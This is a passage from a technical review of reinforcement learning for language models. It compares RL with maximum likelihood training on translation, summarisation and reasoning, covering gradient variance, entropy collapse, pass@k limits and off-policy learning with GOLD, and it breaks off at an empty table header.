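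Gradient variance is likely to be a worse problem for agents, which act over many steps before getting a reward. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) splits the variance into two factors, the squared size of the gradient and the variance of the reward signal after subtracting the baseline. Rare actions have very large gradients, and the paper argues that methods without a critic struggle to control the resulting noise over long tasks. So the case against critics, which rests largely on short outputs, may not apply to agents.

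Translations and summaries are much closer in length to Ahmadian and colleagues' outputs than to an 8,000-token solution. Variance is therefore probably a modest handicap when training on BLEU or ROUGE after a warm start, although Ahmadian and colleagues did not test those rewards. It should be a serious handicap when training starts from a general model that rarely does the task at all, as the calculation for $p=0.001$ suggests. The exact gradient can also vanish in that case, so variance is not the only obstacle.

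### How much information each method receives

Some researchers explain the inefficiency of RL by counting bits. A pass/fail reward can convey no more than its entropy, $-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which measures how uncertain the outcome was. Being shown the correct answer conveys $-\log_2p$ bits, a measure of how unexpected it was. The comparison in *bits per sample* uses these two formulas:

| Probability of success | Pass/fail reward | Correct answer |
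|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 0.001 | 0.01 bits | 10 bits |

The reward is more informative than the answer when the model usually succeeds, and far less informative when it rarely does.

RL provides less information per token than pre-training, and the gap grows with output length. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that each token of text provides about 3 bits for most of pre-training. An RL answer of 10,000 tokens provides at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. For agents that write a million tokens per task, pre-training provides on the order of a million times more information per token. These figures are upper limits, as the article acknowledges, and a model may learn less from either source.

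For BLEU, the ratio is much smaller than a million to one. If a sentence-level score could take 100 equally likely values, it would convey 6.6 bits, while a twenty-token reference at 3 bits per token conveys 60. RL would still be at a disadvantage of about nine to one, but it can score new samples against the same reference repeatedly.

Experiments that train very few parameters support the idea that RL absorbs little information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tests LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains small added matrices. In RL on mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest version, with 3 million trained parameters, matched training of the whole model. About 10,000 problems with 32 samples each provide at most 320,000 bits at one bit per sample, well below the capacity of 3 million parameters. In supervised training, small versions fell behind once the data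 exceeded their capacity.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that although RL with $k$ samples per prompt receives at most $k$ times the entropy of the reward, those few bits are the ones that matter for the task. Features of an output that affect success correlate with the reward, while the rest average out over repeated samples. A reference output doesn't show which of its features matter, so maximum likelihood must learn the incidental details along with the useful ones. If that is right, RL should do better than maximum likelihood when the model has very little capacity to store what it learns.

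They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a version of LoRA that can shrink to a single parameter. Before this training, the model solved 76% of the problems.

| Trained parameters | RL | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

RL clearly outperformed maximum likelihood with so few parameters, but the size of its gain is less certain. Another table in the paper, with starting scores taken from earlier work, lists the same model at 88.2% on GSM8K before training, so part of the rise from 76% may reflect answer format or prompting. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. Their results are also limited to mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning does not restrict the model to 13 parameters, so having to store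 irrelevant details may not hurt maximum likelihood much in normal use.

A speculative essay, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), makes a similar case but adds that a few relevant bits are enough only if the starting model is already close to doing the task. Its evidence includes the claim that supervised training on a model's own successful outputs works less well than RL, even though it has a target at every token. Ahmadian and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on the best of four samples gave lower win rates than leave-one-out RL with four samples in all three columns, for example 73.2% against 77.9% on summaries. These comparisons are weak evidence about learning from references, because the model wrote the outputs itself. The only new information is which output scored best, and picking one of four conveys at most 2 bits.

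Whether the extra bits in a reference are useful depends on the metric. The exact wording of a mathematics solution mostly doesn't affect whether the answer is right, so a pass/fail reward filters out a lot of useless detail. BLEU and ROUGE scores depend on much of the detail that Morris and colleagues count as noise, and maximum likelihood trains on that detail directly, token by token.

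## Whether sampling from the model can find better text

Drawing more samples makes the gradient estimate less noisy, but RL can improve a model only if some of those samples are better than what the model usually writes. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen et al., 2019) argued that such samples are rare in translation.

### Why good tokens stay rare

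After maximum likelihood training, a translation model usually puts most of its probability on a few next tokens, which Choshen and colleagues call peakiness. RL learns only from text that the model samples, typically 1 to 20 outputs per sentence in each of 1 to 100 passes through the data. Training is therefore likely to try only a few different tokens after any given prefix, nearly all of them already probable. BLEU is never negative, so REINFORCE without a baseline raises the probability of whatever it samples. The probable tokens become more probable, and a better token that started with low probability becomes even less likely to be sampled.

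Even without bad luck in sampling, RL can at first make the best token less likely. Suppose the model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.60, eight other passable tokens 0.30 between them, the best token 0.01, and thousands of useless tokens the remaining 0.09. The reward is 2 for the best token, 1 for the most likely and passable tokens, and 0 for the useless ones, so the average reward is 0.92. On average, an RL step changes each token's raw score by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That gives 0.60 × 0.08 = 0.048 for the most likely token and 0.01 × 1.08 = 0.011 for the best one. The most likely token's score rises more than four times as fast, and because the probabilities must add up to one, the best token's probability falls at first. It starts to recover only after the useless tokens have lost most of their probability. Maximum likelihood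 with the best token as the reference would raise that token's score by 0.99 and lower the most likely token's by 0.60.

Choshen and colleagues ran a simulation with rewards of this kind. The program repeatedly chose one token out of 30,715, with starting probabilities taken from a real translation model. The target token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens most probable at the start earned 1, and all others earned 0. Within 100,000 steps, REINFORCE made the target the most probable token only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, roughly the number they estimate for real training. They also had to use a learning rate of 0.1, about a thousand times the usual rate in translation, because lower rates produced no improvement.

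The simulation is harsher than real training in one respect, because it treats each token choice as a separate problem, with no shared parameters. Choshen and colleagues therefore also examined a full translation model. Before RL, the model ranked the reference token first about two thirds of the time, and fourth or lower in about half of the remaining cases. After RL, it ranked the reference token first more often and second less often, with little consistent change in the rest of the top ten.

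### A reward that never varies

RL with BLEU as the reward raised the test score of the full German-to-English translation model from 30.31 to 30.73. When Choshen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

When the reward is constant, the gradient averages zero, but each step still raises the probability of the token the model happened to draw. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, a step might move the drawn one to 0.6 and the other to 0.4. Neither token gains on average, but whichever is drawn, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.97. Many such steps make the model's distribution peakier without teaching it anything about translation.

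Choshen and colleagues suspected that this side effect explained much of the improvement from the real reward too. The average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities fell from 3.45 to 2.82 in that run. Earlier work on text generation had found that sharpening a model's probabilities could by itself match the gains from a form of RL. They also found that the model stopped learning when they subtracted a baseline that brought the average reward to zero, although a baseline should normally help training.

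The experiment shows that a gain in BLEU after RL does not prove that the model learned from BLEU. A reward could still teach a translation model something, because the RL data in this experiment came from the same collection as the maximum likelihood training data, so the model had already seen the best available translations of those sentences.

### Minimum risk training

Much of the work on RL for translation used minimum risk training instead of REINFORCE. For each input, this method samples a set $S$ of outputs, rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one within the set, and maximises the average score under the rescaled probabilities:

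$$Q(y)=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'\in S}p_\theta(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}},\qquad \tilde R=\sum_{y\in S}Q(y)\,r(x,y)$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how evenly $\tilde R$ weights the outputs in the set. Differentiating $\tilde R$ gives each output a weight of $\alpha\,Q(y)\,(r(x,y)-\tilde R)$ on its log-probability gradient. Outputs gain probability if they score above the set's average and lose it if they score below. The weights add up to zero, so probability moves between the sampled outputs rather than away from unsampled ones. Accordingly, minimum risk training increased peakiness only slightly in the simulation, but it too struggled when the target began in third place or lower.

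Choshen and colleagues also proved that minimum risk training does not maximise expected reward. Their counterexample has three outcomes, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5. A single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 0.5 sets all three probabilities, which are $\theta$, $2\theta^2$ and $1-\theta-2\theta^2$. Raising $\theta$ makes the best outcome more likely, but eventually makes the worst one more likely even faster. The expected reward is

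$$R(\theta)=\theta+\tfrac12\,(1-\theta-2\theta^2)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\theta-\theta^2$$

which has its maximum, 0.5625, at $\theta=0.25$. Now let minimum risk training draw two outcomes at a time, with $\alpha=1$. At $\theta=0.25$ its average gradient should be zero, but it isn't:

| Outcomes drawn | Probability | Gradient of $\tilde R$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.063 | −0.89 | −0.056 |
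| $a$ and $c$ | 0.313 | +0.73 | +0.230 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 0.156 | −0.78 | −0.122 |
| The same outcome twice | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | +0.052 |

The gradient is positive, so the method moves past the best value and settles near $\theta=0.295$, where the expected reward is about 0.5605.

The loss in this example is only 0.002, and it arises because one parameter controls all three probabilities. If the model could adjust each probability separately, minimum risk training would put all the probability on $a$, as maximizing expected reward would. Real networks also share parameters across outputs, so the bias affects them too, but the example is little guide to its size in practice. In translation experiments, minimum risk training has often done better than the unbiased method.

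### Translation in a new domain

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, objected that Choshen and colleagues had neglected baselines and control over sampling, and had tested RL where the model had little left to learn. They trained two German–English models by maximum likelihood, one on subtitles of talks and the other on WMT15, a collection built for news translation. They then trained both models on the subtitles with RL, using BLEU as the reward. The subtitles were a new domain only for the news model. The table gives BLEU on subtitles at beam size 5, averaged over three RL runs. The last column shows how much training raised the average probability of the news model's most likely next token.

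| Training | Subtitle model | News model | Rise in peakiness, news model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood only | 34.12 | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| REINFORCE | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
| REINFORCE with average reward as baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |
| Same, with slightly less random sampling | 34.51 | 24.86 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training, 5 samples | 34.68 | 27.08 | 104% |
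| Supervised fine-tuning on subtitles | – | 29.38 | 25% |

With a constant reward, the gains disappeared. In the new domain, it made the model peakier than any other method did, but BLEU fell at the normal learning rate, which is presumably why the table shows the starting score. At a tenth of that rate, BLEU rose by only 0.09 points. Real rewards raised the same model's BLEU by up to 6.7 points, so peakiness cannot explain those gains.

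On familiar data, the best RL method added less than 0.6 points. RL did little there in both studies, and the new results don't explain why a constant reward gained 0.41 points in the earlier experiment. Heidelberg's blog post on RL for translation had described the same pattern in older work, where large gains came mostly for models not yet tuned to the test domain. Choshen and colleagues' suspicion therefore still applies to small gains over a well-trained model, and a run with a constant reward is still a useful check.

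Part of the small gain may also be available without training. Minimum risk training improved the subtitle model by 1.03 points with greedy generation, but by 0.56 points with a beam size of 5. A wider search evidently finds some of the better translations that RL makes more probable. Choshen and colleagues had similarly suggested that reranking a model's most likely outputs might achieve the same effect more easily.

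Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that low-ranked tokens can rise in rank. On familiar data, more reference tokens moved out of the lowest ranks with a higher sampling temperature, and also with a baseline, which lets training make poor samples less likely. But more random sampling did not produce better translations, and it had not helped Razin and colleagues on NarrativeQA either. In the new domain, without a baseline, BLEU was 23.82 at a temperature of 0.8, 22.62 at the normal temperature, and 21.58 at 1.2.

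Supervised fine-tuning still beat the best RL method by 2.3 BLEU points. Minimum risk training recovered about three quarters of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the best version of REINFORCE about half. When a subtitle contains a phrase that the news model ranks very low, fine-tuning immediately raises the probability of each token in the phrase. RL has to sample the phrase, or something close to it, before it can reinforce it. Fine-tuning also increased peakiness much less, as one would expect if it moved probability to new tokens while RL mostly strengthened tokens the model already ranked highly.

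Kiegeland and Kreutzer used BLEU to simulate ratings from people who don't write translations themselves. Supervised fine-tuning is impossible in that situation, so they did not intend the comparison to show which method is better. A developer who has reference translations, however, would have done better to train on them. The experiment doesn't show whether RL after fine-tuning would have improved the model further in the new domain.

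### Fewer tokens to choose from

If RL struggles because it must find a good token among tens of thousands, a smaller vocabulary should help. Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, on translation into English from German, Czech, Russian and Turkish, with about 210,000 to 280,000 sentence pairs per language. Their RL method mixed minimum risk training with maximum likelihood. With 17,000 to 31,000 target tokens, RL added 0.3 BLEU points on average to the maximum likelihood model. With 1,000 tokens, most of them fragments of words, it added 1.2 points. With the smaller vocabulary, RL also moved reference tokens up from many more of the lower ranks in the model's predictions.

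However, the smaller vocabulary made the starting models worse by 1.4 to 3.2 points, and RL did not make up the difference. From German, for example, the scores after RL were 23.2 with the small vocabulary and 25.7 with the large one. A weaker starting model leaves more room for improvement, so the larger gain may not be due to the vocabulary alone.

Yehudai and colleagues then tried to get the same benefit with a normal vocabulary. A translation model's last layer holds a list of numbers, or embedding, for each token it can produce. If two tokens have similar embeddings, reinforcing one also makes the other more likely, so RL doesn't have to sample both. They took these embeddings from BERT, a language model pre-trained on general text, and kept them fixed during RL. The final system scored 1.5 points higher on average than ordinary RL, and professional annotators preferred its translations.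 But BERT's embeddings had already raised the maximum likelihood score by about 1.1 points. The gain from RL itself grew from 0.2 to 0.6 points, which fits the theory but accounts for only about 0.4 of the 1.5 points.

### Falling entropy in reasoning models

Since 2025, most work on RL for language models has used verifiable rewards, and peakiness has returned there under the name of entropy collapse. A summary of *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes tests on eleven models from four families, with three RL algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in accuracy. The relation between accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$ followed the curve

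$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ fitted to the data. If the curve held throughout training, accuracy could never exceed $b-a$, the value at zero entropy, and a model would in effect be spending a fixed stock of randomness.

But the curve describes ordinary training runs, and not every run has to follow it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added a penalty that kept entropy near its level before training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose, and ended higher than in the run where entropy collapsed. So a model can improve without losing much entropy, and entropy collapse may limit how much it improves.

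Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, worked out why entropy usually falls. Let $A$ be a token's reward minus the baseline, and let $L$ be the amount by which its log-probability exceeds the average. Under simplifying assumptions, a policy gradient step changes the entropy of the next-token choice in proportion to

$$-\,\mathbb E_{y_t\sim p_\theta}\big[A(y_t)\,L(y_t)\,p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\big]$$

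Rewarding a token that is already likely lowers entropy, and rewarding an unlikely one raises it. If the model's most likely tokens tend to be the better ones, as they should be after good pre-training, entropy falls on average. The constant-reward runs became peakier for a different reason, and that effect disappears when the average reward is used as a baseline, because $A$ is then zero for every token and training does nothing. Falling entropy alone is therefore not evidence that the reward had no influence on training.

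Details of the algorithm can make entropy fall faster. Under PPO's usual limits, a token with probability 0.01 can reach only 0.012 within a batch, while one with probability 0.8 can reach 0.96. *DAPO* raised the upper limit from 20% to 28% and left the lower one at 20%, and Petrenko and colleagues found that this change keeps entropy stable. They also traced part of the problem to rounding. Common training software stores log-probabilities in a 16-bit format, and the rounding errors make the computed ratio of new to old probabilities too large on average, so increases reach the upper limit too early.

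In their experiments, models that kept more entropy throughout training reached higher test accuracy. Entropy differences only in the last few steps hardly affected accuracy, which suggests that entropy helps by letting the model keep finding new solutions during training. *STARE* (2026) reports a similar benefit from changing the weights of the tokens that affect entropy most. It beat *DAPO* and other methods by 4% to 8% on two years of AIME problems, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

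Entropy can also be too high. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) found that in runs where the reward suddenly collapsed, entropy rose sharply as the collapse began. Suppressing the tokens likely to raise entropy most made training more stable, while suppressing those likely to lower it hastened the collapse. This agrees with the temperature results in translation, where extra randomness made the model worse.

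### Can RL go beyond the base model?

Choshen and colleagues doubted that RL could promote a token the model ranked low. The current dispute is whether RL can promote whole solutions that the model considers unlikely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. This is ordinary accuracy at $k=1$, and at large $k$ it shows what share of problems the model can solve at all.

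RL can raise a model's accuracy while lowering its pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and RL raises one to 100% while the other drops to zero. Average accuracy rises from 1% to 50%, but pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found that RL models were ahead for small $k$ but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RL version at $k=128$. In one of their own training runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the RL model could. They concluded that RL makes a model sample its existing solutions more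 efficiently but doesn't give it new ones.

A model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it rarely solved. Lower entropy explained only part of the narrowing. Raising the RL model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved pass@k slightly, but it remained below the base model's. Their further claim that the RL model's solutions already lie within the base model's distribution has weaker support, because they measured the probability of those solutions under the base model on only two problems. They also left open whether much longer training could move a model beyond its base model.

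Critics accept most of these measurements but dispute that the limit is fundamental. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit to the training problems. A problem the model never solves gives no signal, so the model needs a sequence of problems that leads up to the hard ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can build solutions the base model never produced by improving steps it can already do. If a problem needs ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it succeeds in about 60% of attempts. Whether this is a new ability or a more reliable old one is partly a matter of definition.

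#### Selecting and improving strategies

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled what the model had learned before RL. They replaced the numbers of a small arithmetic system with arbitrary symbols, so that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could not rely on mathematics from pre-training. In some problems, the model had to find the result of several operations on a given starting number. In others, it had to find the starting number from the result. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on worked solutions to problems of 2 to 5 steps. These solutions worked forwards through the operations, worked backwards from the end, or used one of the two methods at random. The table shows accuracy on problems of 6 to 9 steps.

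| Method in the worked solutions | After fine-tuning | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both, at random | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model that had seen both methods quickly learned which one suited each kind of problem, but the models that had seen only one never learned the other. RL made a known method more reliable. The backwards-only model went from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems that asked for the starting number, but stayed near 12% on the rest. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues chained several problems together, RL extended the skill to longer chains only if the fine-tuning data had included chains of two. They note that in another study RL taught a model to combine separate skills, and that long training on hard problems may produce new abilities.

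After maximum likelihood training, the mixed model chose its method at random because the methods in its references were random. Training on references that always used the suitable method might have taught it to choose that method without RL, but the experiment did not include such references. In practice, nobody may know in advance which method suits which problem, in which case a reward supplies information that the references lack.

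#### Is it only sharpening?

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also cite recent work in which rewards unrelated to correctness strengthened a model's habits from pre-training, similar to the constant-reward result in translation. If RL on reasoning only made the model peakier, sharpening the base model's probabilities directly would have the same effect. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried this with Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems, where RL had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They sampled whole outputs in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, which strongly favours likely outputs. This brought no consistent gain on AIME, and on the easier MATH-500 benchmark it recovered 18% of the improvement from RL.

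Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the solutions, but used the RL model's most probable token wherever it differed from the base model's. Replacing these tokens, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement on AIME. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the RL model does, recovered 35% by itself. Keeping that opening and using the base model's own most probable token wherever the two models differed did only slightly better than the opening alone. RL had therefore changed which tokens were most probable at a small number of important positions, and had not merely raised the probability of tokens that already ranked first.

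A larger run, with at least 256 attempts per problem, gave these percentages of problems solved:

| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 61.6 |
| RL model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 61.4 |
| Base model with the RL model's choices | 19.0 | 41.7 | 67.5 |

The RL model's advantage disappeared by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But the combination solved more problems than the RL model alone, so the choices that RL taught can be used without losing variety. The combination's lead over the base model is within the margin of error, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that RL created solutions the base model could never write.

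For translation scored by BLEU, a loss of variety matters less than whether the model samples the references' wording often enough for RL to learn it. If a model is unlikely to sample good text, that text has to come from another source. Yue and colleagues compared RL with distillation, in which they fine-tuned the model on solutions from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model scored well above the base model at every number of attempts they tested. The comparison is uneven because RL had no access to a stronger model's solutions, but it shows a case where maximum likelihood training expanded the range of problems a model could solve and RL did not.

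## Learning from human-written demonstrations as off-policy reinforcement learning

Human-written references contain good wording that the model would rarely sample. Maximum likelihood learns this wording by imitation, but RL can learn it too if the training program takes outputs from the data set instead of generating them. RL researchers call this off-policy learning because the text doesn't come from the model being trained. The model no longer has to explore or generate text during training, but the program has to account for the difference between how often people and the model would write the same text.

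### Correcting for a different writer

A policy gradient is an average over the model's own outputs. Let $b(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a human writer produces output $y$. Multiplying and dividing by $b$ gives an average over human outputs instead:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb E_{y\sim b}\left[\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{b(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

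The fraction is the importance weight, so an output that the model writes twice as often as people do counts double. The correction is exact if people could write anything the model could write.

In practice, nobody can compute this weight for a human reference, because data sets don't record how likely the translator was to write it. Most inputs have only one reference, which is too few to estimate that probability.

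Knowing $b$ would not solve the problem, because the weight is a product of one ratio per token and can vary enormously. Suppose a writer chooses between two equally likely words at each of twenty positions, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The ratios are then 1.5 and 0.5, so the weight can range from about one in a million to about 3,325. It averages 1, but its standard deviation is about 9.3, and a typical reference, with ten of each ratio, has a weight of only 0.056. A few references with very large weights would dominate the gradient.

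### Maximum likelihood as a policy gradient

The same trick works in reverse. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, write the maximum likelihood gradient as an average over the model's own samples. For an input with a single reference $y^*$,

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf 1[y=y^*]}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

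where $\mathbf 1[y=y^*]$ is 1 if the sample is an exact copy of the reference and 0 otherwise. Maximum likelihood is therefore equivalent to RL with a peculiar reward: an exact copy earns one divided by its probability, and a perfect paraphrase earns nothing.

If the model gives the reference a probability of one in a million, sampling it would earn a reward of a million, but this would happen on average once in a million samples. The two factors cancel, so the reference has its full effect on training no matter how unlikely it is. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same effect by saying that supervised fine-tuning in effect sets the probability of encountering a correct output to one.

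Wu, Zhou and colleagues overstate the size of the gradients when they argue that the factor $1/p$ makes them excessively large for unlikely references, and that this destabilises training and harms generalisation. An algorithm that sampled outputs from the model and weighted their rewards by $1/p$ would have enormous variance, but maximum likelihood takes the reference directly from the data. Its gradient with respect to a reference token's raw score is $1-p$, which never exceeds 1. This gradient is still largest for the reference tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability, whether or not they are worth learning.

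### How GOLD works

In *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, Pang and He (2020) developed a practical form of off-policy RL called GOLD (generation by off-policy learning from demonstrations). They argue that exploration helps little in text generation because there is no reliable reward for recognising good outputs that differ from the reference.

The exact importance weight for the token at position $t$ is the product of the ratios for all tokens up to and including that one. Pang and He found that training with these products was slow and sensitive to hyperparameters, so they kept only the ratio for the token itself. This biases the gradient, which is now correct only if a person writes the prefix and the model chooses the next token.

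For the unknown human probabilities, they assume that each of the $N$ references in the data set is equally likely. The denominator is then a constant, which they drop, leaving the model's own probability of the token as the weight:

$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_t\,p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\;Q_t\;\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $Q_t$ is the return, the sum of the rewards from position $t$ onwards. Maximum likelihood has the same formula without the weight and the return.

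Dropping the denominator changes the relative weights of tokens as well as their overall scale. If people and the model both use a word with probability 0.01, the correct ratio is 1, but GOLD's weight is 0.01. Unusual wording therefore gets little weight even when the model uses it as often as people do. GOLD is better understood as a new loss that favours tokens to which the model already gives high probability than as an accurate correction for the text having been written by people instead of the model.

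Two of the three rewards that Pang and He tested use $p_{\text{MLE}}$, the probability that a model trained by maximum likelihood gives to each reference token, to estimate how typical the wording is.

| Variant | Reward | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GOLD-δ | 1 at the end of every reference | All references count equally, and the return is 1 at every position |
| GOLD-p | $\log p_{\text{MLE}}$ for each token | One very unlikely token lowers the return sharply |
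| GOLD-s | $p_{\text{MLE}}$ for each token | An unlikely token loses its own credit, but later tokens can make up for it |

None of these rewards uses BLEU or ROUGE. The last two are also safe only on references. A model trained by maximum likelihood can give its highest probability to an empty output, and RL on the model's own samples would then train it to produce empty outputs.

To reduce noise, GOLD-p and GOLD-s sum rewards over only the current token and the next five, and set a minimum for $p_{\text{MLE}}$. GOLD-p also adds 60 to every return to keep it positive. With the minimum of 0.01 used for the larger models, its returns lie between about 32 and 60, which is fairly close to using a constant return. GOLD-s, with a minimum of 0.1, has returns from 0.6 to 6, so it distinguishes much more strongly between typical and unusual passages.

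Training starts from a model that has already learned the task by maximum likelihood. A second copy of the model is used to weight each token in the references. The weight is the probability the copy assigns to the token, or a minimum value, usually between 0.1 and 0.2, if the probability is lower. The program updates the copy to match the current model only every 1,000 to 5,000 steps, so that the weights change slowly. For each batch, it multiplies each token's weight by the return and takes a gradient step. The program never generates text, and this stage usually took less time than the maximum likelihood training.

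### What GOLD achieved

Pang and He first tested GOLD on small recurrent networks of 10 and 20 million parameters. One network generated questions from a passage and an answer, and the other summarised news articles from CNN/Daily Mail. For comparison, they continued training the maximum likelihood models with REINFORCE, alternating its updates with maximum likelihood updates. The reward was BLEU for questions and ROUGE-2 for summaries.

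| Training | Questions: BLEU | Questions: perplexity | Summaries: ROUGE-2 | Summaries: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 14.23 | 29 | 17.10 | 20 |
| Maximum likelihood, then policy gradient | 14.55 | – | 17.35 | – |
| GOLD-δ | 14.96 | 111 | 17.16 | 133 |
| GOLD-p | 15.93 | 149 | 17.31 | 144 |
| GOLD-s | 16.10 | 158 | 17.81 | 30 |
| GOLD, then policy gradient | 16.38 | – | 18.14 | – |

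On question generation, GOLD-s raised BLEU by 1.9 points without using it as a reward, while RL on BLEU raised it by 0.3. GOLD-δ, which uses only the token weight, raised it by 0.7 and produced almost none of GOLD-s's gain on summaries. Most of the improvement therefore depended on estimating how typical each passage of a reference is.

The policy gradient runs used networks without large-scale pre-training, and RL improved both networks slightly, so the runs are not evidence that RL underperforms maximum likelihood on pre-trained models. RL also added about 0.3 points to each GOLD model. Pang and He tried MIXER too, but it brought no clear benefit, and its best BLEU on question generation was 14.71.

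They also list three RL summarisation systems from other groups, with richer rewards than ROUGE-2 alone. One used human preferences and gained 0.62 ROUGE-2 points over its own maximum likelihood baseline. Another gained 0.67 by combining ROUGE with rewards for covering key content and for following logically from the reference. The third lost 0.12. GOLD-s gained 0.71, a negligible lead over the best of these, though it needed neither sampling nor a task-specific reward.

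GOLD also worked with BART, a 406-million-parameter model pre-trained on about 3.3 billion words of general text. Pang and He used BART for the first two tasks and for XSum, a set of one-sentence summaries of BBC news. For German-to-English translation, they used a smaller Transformer with no general pre-training.

| Task and metric | Maximum likelihood | GOLD-p | GOLD-s | Perplexity, maximum likelihood → GOLD-s |
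|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, BLEU | 20.68 | 21.42 | 21.98 | 6.0 → 7.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-2 | 21.28 | 22.01 | 22.09 | 5.4 → 9.6 |
| XSum, ROUGE-2 | 22.08 | 22.26 | 22.58 | 5.1 → 6.9 |
| Translation, BLEU | 34.64 | 35.33 | 35.45 | 5.3 → 6.9 |

Crowdworkers compared 200 pairs of BART outputs for each of the first three tasks. They preferred GOLD-s to maximum likelihood by 38% to 28.5% on questions, 37.5% to 24.5% on CNN/Daily Mail and 35% to 21.5% on XSum, with ties for the rest. A sign test that leaves out the ties gives p-values of about 0.01 to 0.03 for the two summary tasks and about 0.1 for questions. For summaries, the workers saw the reference instead of the article and chose the output closer in meaning to the reference, so they didn't directly judge whether a summary was true to the article.

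### Precision and recall

Pang and He explain these results as a trade-off between precision and recall. A model has high recall if it gives reasonable probability to everything people write, and high precision if nearly all its outputs are good. Maximum likelihood rewards recall, because a single reference with a probability near zero makes the loss very large. A metric such as BLEU rewards precision, because it scores only the model's own outputs.

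This is how GOLD can raise both BLEU and perplexity. Suppose a model gives nine of ten reference tokens a probability of 0.5 and the tenth 0.01. Its perplexity is 3.0. If training raises the nine to 0.8 but the tenth falls to one in a million, perplexity rises to 4.9, even though the model predicts the other nine tokens much better. Pang and He found this pattern in the GOLD models, which gave many more reference tokens a probability near 1 but gave a small number a probability near 0.

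Higher precision also made the models less dependent on the method of generating text. The table shows the recurrent networks' validation scores.

| Method of generation | Questions, maximum likelihood | Questions, GOLD-s | Summaries, maximum likelihood | Summaries, GOLD-s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
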